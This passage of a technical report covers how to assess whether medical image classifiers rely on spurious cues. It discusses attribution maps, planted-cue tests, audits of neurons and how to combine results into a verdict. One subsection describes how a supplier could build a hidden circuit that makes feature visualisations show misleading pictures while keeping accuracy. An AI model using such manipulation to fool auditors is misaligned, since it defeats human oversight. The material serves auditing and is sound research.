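The hand-sign maps clearly beat random order on both insertion and deletion. The plant maps did slightly better than random on insertion but worse on deletion. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to the leaf filling most of the picture, which leaves plenty of evidence after the most important region is removed. The choice of control may also contribute, because random deletion scatters holes over the whole leaf and damages its texture everywhere, whereas deletion in Grad-CAM's order removes compact areas. Deleting random patches of a similar shape would be a fairer comparison.

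Deletion can also miss a cue when another cue is enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia if an X-ray shows either a cloudy lung or a portable scanner's marker. When both are present, covering only one doesn't change the prediction, even though the classifier uses both.

The network may also react to the hole itself, as it can with other edits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which deals with text, therefore treats masking as valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs. Few image classifiers are trained this way. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages results over black, average-coloured and blurred fills, which makes them less dependent on any one choice. Each fill has its own fault. Tokas and colleagues explain that blurring keeps much of a region's colour, while the network may respond to a black patch itself.

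Assessors should also check which measure of "faithfulness" a study uses, because *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. One measure tests whether the attributions add up to the change in the score. Integrated gradients passes this test for any network.

### Planting a cue

In a *planted-cue experiment*, researchers put a known spurious feature into the training data, so they know which feature to expect the network to rely on. Tokas and colleagues added a block of solid colour at a fixed place in the training images, using a different colour for each class. They raised the share of images with a block from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained a classifier at each step. As the share rose, the classifiers' performance on images without the block fell further below their performance on images like those they had trained on, which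 showed that they were relying less on real content.

A sound concept method should then give lower scores to real concepts, such as "smiling". The table shows the correlation, across the eleven classifiers, between the average size of a method's concept scores and each classifier's reliance on real content. For a sound method, this correlation should be close to 1.

| Method | CelebA (faces) | COCO-Stuff (objects and scenes) |
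| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV (concept activation vectors) | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 features | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP features | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP features | 0.66 | −0.63 |

PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier using only concepts, and takes the simpler model's weights as the explanation. With ResNet-18 features on CelebA, its concept scores rose as real reliance on concepts fell. The scores jumped when every training image had a block, and Tokas and colleagues suggest that the imitation then produced arbitrarily large weights. Assessors most need to catch classifiers that rely entirely on a planted block, so this failure is serious even if one extreme case accounts for much of the −0.84. Scores from the other two versions of PCBM rose with reliance on concepts in the face dataset but fell with it in the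 scene dataset. TCAV's scores were not significantly related to reliance in either dataset.

Hide and Seek is Tokas and colleagues' own method. It is a form of occlusion that finds images showing a concept, hides the region containing the concept and measures how the output changes. It can't test concepts without a location, such as lighting. The experiment also didn't check whether any method could locate the coloured block itself, and the block is much more obvious than the traces that identify a hospital. A method that fails with the block is a poor choice for subtler cues, but passing doesn't show that it would detect them.

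### Repeating the map with other networks

Assessors can also retrain a network and compare the resulting maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson did this with six pretrained networks, which they adapted to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They kept each network's features fixed and trained a small final part ten times. Grad-CAM maps from the ten versions of the same network were similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99.

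Maps from different networks agreed much less. Two of the networks predicted people's ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63. But the average correlation between different networks' occlusion maps was near zero, except between two closely related designs, where it was 0.35. Grad-CAM maps agreed somewhat better, perhaps partly because they are so coarse.

The high agreement within each network is less impressive than it looks because all ten versions shared the same features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared attributions from models that had nearly equal accuracy and gave the same answer to the same input. The attributions often differed markedly when only the starting weights differed.

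Maps may disagree because the networks really use different cues, so disagreement does not prove that the maps are unfaithful. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the two related networks turned out to respond to image quality rather than authenticity, so their maps should differ from the others. Agreement also proves little, since Guided Backpropagation would produce similar maps for almost any set of networks because it mostly traces the picture. The comparison does show that a map describes one trained network. The hospital can't use a map of version 2.1 as evidence about version 2.2, or to learn which signs of pneumonia matter in general.

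### Manipulating feature visualisations

A supplier could make a feature visualisation show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building a small circuit into an ImageNet network. Part of the circuit distinguishes natural photographs from artificial visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. A unit that detects feathers still works as before on photographs, but during visualisation the circuit connects it to a different unit, so the resulting picture shows a doughnut. A further change made units display the Mona Lisa. Manipulating every visualisation in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using another technique on a ResNet-50, they made all 512 visualisations in one layer look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

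Few suppliers are likely to go to such trouble, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate similar units to photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were hardly more similar to those from cat photographs than the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since they respond to simple textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that researchers believe detect parts of objects.

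The method also has a mathematical limit. A visualisation shows roughly where a unit's response is highest, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that even someone who knows both the highest and the lowest point can't reliably predict the unit's response to a new image. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and warn regulators against relying on them to audit a network that someone else trained.

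### What attribution cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for attribution methods that are complete and linear. *Linear* here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

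For example, an image might have one pixel with a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline might be black, or 0. Network A always gives a score of 0.4. Network B gives a score of |x − 0.4|, where x is the brightness. Both networks score 0.4 at the actual brightness and at the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of 0 for both. But brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises B's score to 0.5 and leaves A's unchanged. A pixel with an attribution of zero can therefore still affect the network's score.

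The theorem extends this to any attribution and any behaviour near the image, showing that some model has both, whether for a single feature or a group of features. An assessor who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of judging better than chance whether the network is sensitive to a feature. For example, a rule that guarantees a 70% chance of detecting sensitivity can't guarantee less than a 70% chance of a false alarm.

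The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave as required within that range and bend sharply outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

This is a worst-case result and might not apply to networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested, with small networks on three image datasets, whether the attributions of individual pixels predicted how the output would change when those pixels changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Single pixels are a harsh test, since assessors usually care about whole regions, but the results give no reason to expect that trained networks avoid the problem.

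The theorem still allows some reliable methods. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the image. An assessor can also skip attribution and run the classifier on many altered copies of the image. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detection. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

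They advise defining the question first and then looking for the method that answers it most directly. The hospital's claim is about whether covering the markers changes the classifier's prediction. Testing it requires running the classifier twice per X-ray, once with the markers visible and once with them covered, plus the control edits, but doesn't require a heat map.

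## What interpretability evidence adds to an assessment

The hospital already suspects that the classifier relies on the markers, so it can test this by covering them. Explanations would add most to an assessment if they revealed cues that nobody had suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues found one such cue, the copyright tag on the horse pictures, by sorting the classifier's attribution maps into groups.

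### Clustering attribution maps

Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), lets a person look at a few groups of maps instead of thousands of single ones. Delzer and Bender describe how it works:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of interest and, if useful, shrink it.
2. Score the similarity of neighbouring maps as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. With σ = 1, maps at a distance of 1 score 0.61 and maps at a distance of 3 score 0.01. Pairs that are not close neighbours get zero.
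3. Give each map a short list of coordinates that places similar maps close together. These come from the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix, S contains the similarities and D contains each map's total similarity to the others.
4. Look for clusters in these coordinates and inspect the images in each one.

Horse pictures whose maps all highlight the same spot near the bottom edge form their own cluster, which a person can recognise at a glance. The cluster only raised the suspicion that the classifier was relying on the tag at that spot, until removing the tag and pasting it onto other pictures confirmed it.

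The method works best when a cue is always in the same place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma on skin photographs. They had added a dark circular border, like the view through a microscope, to some of the melanoma images. Clustering the maps exposed the border but not the rulers that doctors often place beside malignant lesions, because a ruler can be anywhere in the picture. The rulers did form a cluster when they used relevance scores from the network's inner layers, which reflect what a feature is more than where it is.

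### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after planting a cue in one class of the training images. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To find out whether a network relied on a cue, without using explanations, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

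They then tried three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, concept activation vectors, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They compared the maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
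| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag present: faulty network's map and a mask of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: sound network's map and a mask of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: faulty network's map and sound network's map | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When a faulty network relied on the tag, the maps highlighted it, so a user who suspected the tag could have seen it there. But the maps also highlighted the tag for sound networks, whose answers it hardly ever changed, so a user who trusted the maps might have rejected a good classifier. On images without the tag, the gradient maps of faulty and sound networks differed considerably, but this would not help a user who has only one network. None of the maps reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background.

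When the researchers tested for each cue by name, concept vectors revealed the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. They also caused fewer false alarms. If the user tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. The rankings of training images helped only if the user started from an image that contained the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

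| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient maps averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people slightly more cautious about the faulty classifier, moving their ratings only to the middle of the scale. People rejected it only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Showing people the influential training images lowered their ratings of the sound and faulty classifiers equally. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large user study in which attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

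### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores for maps are hard to interpret. In their simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on a measure where perfect maps scored 1. For each planted cue, they trained 200 classifiers on simple drawings of shapes, 100 that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. In place of a human user, they trained a second network to tell from one explanation whether a classifier relied on the cue. They trained this network on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

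| Explanation | Flat shapes, square in corner | Flat shapes, added noise | 3D shapes, square in corner | 3D shapes, added noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 71.7% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 56.9% |

The explanations therefore contained information about the cue, even when the cue was noise spread over the whole image. With 3D shapes, the second network was at least 98% accurate when given maps of images that had no cue and belonged to unrelated classes. People could see nothing unusual in these maps. A perfect map of such an image would look the same for both kinds of classifier, so the second network probably detected side effects of the training.

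This result is compatible with the earlier failure because the second network learned from 140 classifiers, and the researchers knew which of them relied on the cue. Researchers cannot assemble such a collection for a cue they do not suspect. Cardozo and colleagues recommend research into how to extract the hidden information.

### Measuring reliance instead of looking at maps

Some newer methods turn explanations into numbers for a whole test set. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, present one called OSCAR, which compares three networks. The first is the classifier under test. The second does the same task but learned from images balanced by a suspected attribute, such as sex. The third predicts the attribute itself. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their attribution in each image and takes the median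 rank of each region. Suppose the ranks for a classifier of hair colour are as follows:

| Region | Classifier under test | Balanced classifier | Gender classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Forehead | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Jaw | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The tested classifier's ranks have a correlation of 0.8 with the gender classifier's and 0.4 with the balanced classifier's. The other two networks have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The *partial correlation* removes whatever the balanced classifier explains:

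(0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.2²)) = 0.80

A value this high suggests that the classifier relies on the same image regions as a gender classifier would, more than the task requires. In this example, the jaw accounts for the high value.

Achara and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 images of faces or chest X-rays, only 50 of which were exceptions to the link between the label and gender or sex. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. When they raised the share of exceptions to as much as 40%, the partial correlation fell to around zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, while worst-group accuracy rose. The partial correlation therefore tracks how strongly a classifier relies on gender or sex.

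They also tested how well a simple model could predict the attribute from each ResNet-50's features. For X-rays, the AUROC was 0.924 when the ResNet-50 was trained on the skewed images and 0.909 when it was trained on balanced ones. For faces, the figures were 0.982 and 0.972. Yet the networks trained on balanced images were much more accurate on their worst group. Finding information about the scanner in a classifier's features therefore does not show that the classifier uses it.

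OSCAR requires labels for an attribute that somebody already suspects the classifier is using, and with those labels a group test measures the harm more directly. Unlike a group test, OSCAR also locates the cue in the image, which can help when people can't see the cue themselves.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove patches of an image one at a time. A vision transformer can process an image with a patch missing, so there is no black or blurred square for the network to react to. The influence of a patch is the amount by which confidence falls without it. Kang and colleagues compare the patches outside a hand-drawn box around the object with those inside it, using two ratios:

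- average index = mean influence outside the box / mean influence inside
- maximum index = highest influence outside the box / highest influence inside

Suppose the mean influence is 0.001 outside the box and 0.004 inside, so the average index is reassuringly low at 0.25. If one patch outside the box contains a watermark and has an influence of 0.06, while the strongest patch on the object has 0.03, the maximum index is 2, which shows the watermark's influence.

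On ImageNet, networks with the same architecture but different training differed substantially in how much they relied on an object's surroundings. In some classes, several networks depended on watermarks or backgrounds for many images. The indices treat everything outside the box around the object as suspect and everything inside it as legitimate, so they would count the water behind a waterbird as spurious and miss scanner traces within the lungs.

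*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use both an image and a text, such as an X-ray and a report. The method searches for small edits to the image and the text that together change the answer, without needing a list of suspected cues. It then restores the original image and text separately to see how much each one matters. Suppose the score for the original answer (its log-odds) is −2 with both edited, 2 with only the image restored, −1 with only the text restored and 4 with both restored. Of the total rise of 6, the image contributes 4, the text 1 and their combination 1. If these contributions are unusual compared with those for other inputs, the method flags the prediction for a person to review.

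Hasić and colleagues planted a small marker in a corner of 2% of the inputs for a handwritten-digit classifier and, in a separate experiment, a hospital marker in 6% of the studies in a collection of chest X-rays with reports. Their method detected reliance on the markers with an AUROC of 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. It also located the markers, with an overlap between the predicted and true areas of 0.97 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But the method looks for unusual predictions, and these markers were rare. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on a common shortcut may look typical, so the method might have missed the copyright tag, which appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures.

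### Auditing the parts of a network

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label the neurons of a network instead of explaining single predictions. An audit with SemanticLens has five steps:

1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most and crop them to the part that matters. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images were enough.
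2. Convert the crops into lists of numbers with a vision-language model such as CLIP, and average them. Users can then compare the neuron with words.
3. Write down valid and spurious concepts for the class. A neuron's alignment with a concept is its similarity to the concept minus its similarity to an empty text.
4. Calculate how much each neuron contributes to predictions of the class.
5. Inspect the important neurons that match no concept on either list.

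For the class "ox" in an ImageNet ResNet-50, some important neurons matched valid concepts such as curved horns. Others responded to carts, palm trees, watermarks or Indian people, because many training photographs show oxen working in fields. The researchers found several of these cues only in the fifth step, when they inspected neurons that had no label. In each of 26 other classes, at least one important neuron matched a spurious or background concept, such as snow for "shovel".

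Dreyer and colleagues then measured how much the cues mattered. They generated pictures that showed a cart, a palm tree or an Indian person but no ox, and compared the "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When the pictures contained one cue, the scores separated them from the real photographs with an AUROC above 0.98, so a single cue rarely misled the network. When the pictures contained all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. The cues therefore mattered mainly in combination, which the neuron labels alone could not have shown.

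Audits like this still need experts. Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual cluster of predictions or neurons may reflect sound medical reasoning that the network rarely needs. A cue can also be too common to stand out. A timestamp they added to images of diseased digestive tracts did not clearly appear as an outlier. When they brightened some chest X-rays, the map of neurons did not clearly show the change, but clustering the predictions did. They eventually found every cue they considered, but they had planted these cues or already knew them from earlier work. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset would not know when to stop looking or which method to try next.

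Once an expert has recognised a cue, the method can find more images that contain it. It learns a direction in the network's features from a few examples and ranks the remaining images along that direction. The expert checks the highest-ranked images, corrects the labels and repeats the process. A hospital could use this to assemble the groups for a group test without inspecting every X-ray.

### Using explanations to correct a classifier

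Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting classifiers when data are scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In at least one class, the cue agreed with the class label in 98% of the images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. The table shows the average accuracy over the groups. Methods that need group labels received correct ones.

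| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital colours | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |

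The last two columns show methods based on explanations. RR-ClArC finds the direction of the cue in the network's features and penalises the network for being sensitive to it. CFKD edits images until the network's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the class really changed. If the class did not change, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favours it in some ways. Bender helped develop it, and a second network trained on unbiased images served as the expert. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse training images, which probably made it less effective. On a version of the tissue data with the cue distributed differently, CFKD brought no improvement, while deep feature reweighting raised average group accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%.

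Most of the other methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which worked almost perfectly for the background brightness of the squares. For the watermark, which varied in strength, SpRAy put 30 images in one of the rare groups, and only 20% of them belonged there. For gender, it produced no usable labels. It often grouped the faces by background colour instead, which apparently also predicted hair colour in this small sample. SpRAy may therefore have found a real cue that nobody had planted, but there were no labels to check this. Delzer and Bender usually had to mark the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have obtained the same results.

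With only two validation images from a rare group, choosing between corrected networks depends partly on luck. A network that is right on 75% of such images will get both right 56% of the time, one right 38% and neither 6%. On the smiling faces, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the correct labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's much poorer ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups. A hospital in this position needs more X-rays from the rare group before it can tell whether any correction has worked.

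### Proposing a cue and then testing it

These results support using explanations only to propose cues that a classifier may rely on. Assessors should then test each cue with edited images or new data, and count only the test results towards the verdict.

The melanoma classifier that Dreyer and colleagues audited shows why the last part matters. An analysis with SemanticLens suggested that the network relied on reddish skin and blue plasters as signs of a harmless lesion, and slightly on rulers as signs of melanoma. The researchers removed the 40 neurons they had linked to such cues, out of 512 in the layer before the output. According to the explanation, this should have solved the problem, and accuracy on clean images of melanoma even rose slightly.

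The researchers then edited clean images by adding a red tint or pasting in plasters and rulers from other photographs. The red tint still lowered the network's accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining with such artefacts added at random made the network much less sensitive to them. The drop in accuracy is surprising because the audit had linked red skin to harmless lesions, so a tint should have made the network more likely to classify them correctly. Perhaps the artificial tint differs from naturally red skin. Testing the network on real photographs of lesions on red skin would help to settle whether this explains the drop. Until then, the verdict should record only that the network is sensitive to the tint.

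An assessor should not test a cue on the same images that suggested it. Suppose a hospital checks 20 clusters of X-rays for unusually high error rates, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per cluster. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The hospital should therefore repeat the check on new X-rays.

One objection is that rigorous interpretation is itself a form of evaluation. Engineers know what each part of an aeroplane does, and Dreyer and colleagues argue that the components of AI models need similar verification. Behavioural tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, but understanding the mechanism could also show how a model would behave in others.

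This is a good argument for interpretations that make predictions and survive attempts to refute them. Removing patches or editing an image already tests the classifier's behaviour. Removing the 40 neurons tested the explanation itself and showed that it was incomplete. An interpretation that passes such tests gives intrinsic grounds for trust, because it concerns the classifier's reasoning. But the comparison with aeroplanes is limited, because engineers design each part for a known purpose, while a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, as Dreyer and colleagues found in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

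### Why finding no bad cue proves little

Suppose 100 of 200 classifiers are faulty because they rely on a hidden spurious cue. An audit exposes 30 of these and raises false alarms on 20 of the 100 sound ones. Of the 150 that pass, 70 (47%) are faulty, compared with 50% before the audit. If the audit had exposed 90 of the faulty classifiers, with the same false alarms, only 11% of those that passed would be faulty. How much a clean result should raise confidence in a classifier therefore depends on the audit's detection rate, which is unknown for unsuspected cues in real classifiers.

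A supplier can estimate this rate for known cues by training copies of the classifier with planted cues and asking an auditor who doesn't know the cues to find them. If the auditor finds all of 10 planted cues, the detection rate for cues of that kind is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. But people can plant only cues they have thought of, and a tag in the corner is much easier to find than a slight difference in contrast across the whole image. A supplier that reports finding no spurious cues should therefore report which planted cues the auditor found and missed in the same audit.

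## Combining the results into a verdict

The tests give the hospital a separate result for each part of its claim, and it still has to decide whether to use the classifier. Combining the results into a single score would make that decision easy and classifiers easy to compare, but it could hide the weakness that matters for this use.

### Nine qualities in 326 models

Hesse and colleagues measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet models: accuracy, three kinds of robustness (to adversarial perturbations, corruptions and unusual renderings), calibration error, class balance, object focus, shape bias and the number of parameters, a proxy for the computation a model needs. Class balance is high if accuracy and average confidence vary little between classes. Object focus is high if accuracy drops little when the background changes. They left out explainability and the detection of unknown classes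 because the results would depend on the explanation or detection method added to each network.

To isolate the effect of a training method, they compared similar sets of networks trained with and without it. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Quality | Adversarial training (11 models) | Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning (25) | Vision-language model (24) |
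| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.82 → 0.74* | 0.81 → 0.84* | 0.81 → 0.74* |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 → 0.52* | 0.16 → 0.24* | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Robustness to unusual renderings | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.58 → 0.73* | 0.56 → 1.00* |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.0044 → 0.0337* |
| Class balance | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.81* | 0.79 → 0.90* |
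| Object focus | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95* | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 → 0.72* | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.35 → 0.56* |
| Parameters, in millions | 86 → 86 | 94 → 95 | 152 → 275* |

The robustness figures are shares of ordinary accuracy. The calibration error combines two measures, so it isn't comparable with the ECE values in earlier sections.

Self-supervised pre-training improved most qualities, perhaps partly because it often uses more images. The gains depended on fine-tuning the whole network. When developers trained only the final layer, accuracy was 0.75 and object focus was 0.88, compared with 0.81 and 0.93 for ordinary networks. Vision-language models treated classes more evenly, but their calibration error was almost eight times as high.

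Accuracy can stay the same while other qualities change a lot. One recipe that trains networks for 600 passes through the images left accuracy at about 0.80, but raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47 and lowered corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06. The gain in adversarial robustness needs checking, because networks that never trained on attacks rarely resist them so well, and gradient masking could produce the same score. Hesse and colleagues measured adversarial robustness with the FGSM and PGD attacks, and report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall.

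Across all 326 models, most qualities improve together. More accurate models tend to have better class balance, object focus and adversarial robustness. This is consistent with the losses from adversarial training, because a better network can be both more accurate and more robust even if adversarial training still lowers its accuracy somewhat.

Calibration is the main exception. Hesse and colleagues report in one passage that calibration error correlates significantly only with robustness to unusual renderings, class balance and shape bias, and in another that it also falls as accuracy rises. Either way, calibration is too weakly linked to most other qualities for a hospital to infer it from them.

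### What an average hides

Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into one number, the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy):

QUBA = (1 / Σwᵢ) × Σ wᵢ × (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's result for quality i, and wᵢ is the weight of that quality. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ are calculated over the collection of models, without the top and bottom 10%. The sign is reversed for calibration error and number of parameters, so that a higher score is always better. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the other four qualities, which include accuracy and number of parameters, 1 each. The weights add up to 6, so a model whose calibration is one standard deviation better scores 1/6, or about 0.17, higher.

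| Model | QUBA score | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Calibration error | Class balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.0039 | 0.83 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.0130 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.0023 | 0.81 |
| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.0130 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.0048 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.31 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.0021 | 0.75 |

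Hiera-B-Plus ranks above ConvNeXtV2-B although its calibration error is more than five times as high. ResNet-50 ranks 214th but is better calibrated than any of the top five. A hospital that flags X-rays above a fixed probability needs a well-calibrated model, but it could not identify one from the score.

Hiera-B-Plus makes up for its poor calibration mainly with its class balance, and the two may be connected. Half of the class balance measure is higher when a model's average confidence is similar across classes. A model that reported a confidence of 0.1 for every image would get a perfect score on that half, even though its confidence wouldn't show which predictions were more likely to be right.

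Hesse and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by recalculating the means and standard deviations from random sets of 100 models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.97, so the choice of models matters little, but this doesn't justify the weights. They also doubled the weight of one quality or group of qualities at a time. EVA02-B/14 came first in five of these versions, while the Hiera models dominated when class balance counted double.

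### Averages, minimum limits and pairwise comparisons

A weighted average lets strength in one quality compensate for weakness in another, which is reasonable if the user would accept the exchange. Someone sorting holiday photographs may accept somewhat worse calibration in return for a smaller network, but in a hospital, lower electricity costs can't make up for missed cases of pneumonia.

If a model must meet a separate requirement for each property, a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another. Suppose a user requires an adversarial robustness of at least 0.25 and a calibration error of at most 0.004. Of the five models with the highest QUBA scores, only ConvNeXtV2-B meets both requirements. EVA02-B/14 has the best average but fails because its adversarial robustness is too low.

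Limits also have the drawback that a classifier that misses one slightly fails just like one that misses it by 30 points. A good classifier can also fail by chance. The hospital's claim contains 23 numerical limits, counting each group separately. If a classifier meets them all and has a 90% chance of passing each test, it will pass all 23 only 9% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. For an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs a 99% chance on each. Because the groups overlap, the real chance of passing them all would be higher, but the hospital still needs a larger test set than any single limit would require.

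Requiring a classifier to pass every test also protects patients. A classifier that truly breaks one limit can pass the whole assessment only if it passes the test for that limit. If the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie on the right side of the limit, this happens at most about 2.5% of the time. Adding more limits can't increase this risk.

Results can also be combined by outranking, a family of multi-criteria methods that compares two models at a time and adds up the weights of the qualities on which each is better. ConvNeXtV2-B is better than Hiera-B-Plus on six of the nine qualities in QUBA, which carry 3.5 of the 6 points of weight, so it wins this comparison. The QUBA score ranks Hiera-B-Plus higher because the score also counts the size of each lead, and Hiera-B-Plus has a very large lead in class balance. Many outranking methods add a veto, so that a model can't win if it is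 far worse on even one quality. Pairwise comparisons can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

When deciding whether to use a classifier, the hospital should first apply minimum limits. If several classifiers pass, it can use an average or pairwise comparisons to choose among them.

### Building an assurance case

A list of passed tests doesn't explain why they support the claim. Safety engineers use an *assurance case* for this. It has four parts:

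- the claim;
- the argument, which divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it;
- the evidence for each smaller claim;
- the doubts that remain, including anything that could make the evidence misleading.

Suppose the hospital tests version 2.1 on all 12,000 eligible X-rays that its emergency department took in 2026, one per patient. Of these patients, 1,200 have pneumonia. Portable scanners took 1,500 of the X-rays. The classifier abstains on 870 X-rays. All results below are illustrative.

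| Requirement | Result and 95% confidence interval | Met? | Doubt left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags at least 95% of X-rays with pneumonia | 1,062 of 1,100: 96.5% (95.3–97.5%) | Yes | Radiologists may overlook the same faint cases |
| Flags at most 20% of X-rays without it | 1,611 of 10,030: 16.1% (15.4–16.8%) | Yes | Other lung diseases may be more common in 2027 |
| Flags at least 90% of pneumonia on portable scanners | 142 of 170: 83.5% (77.2–88.4%) | **No** | The cause could be the scanner or the patients |
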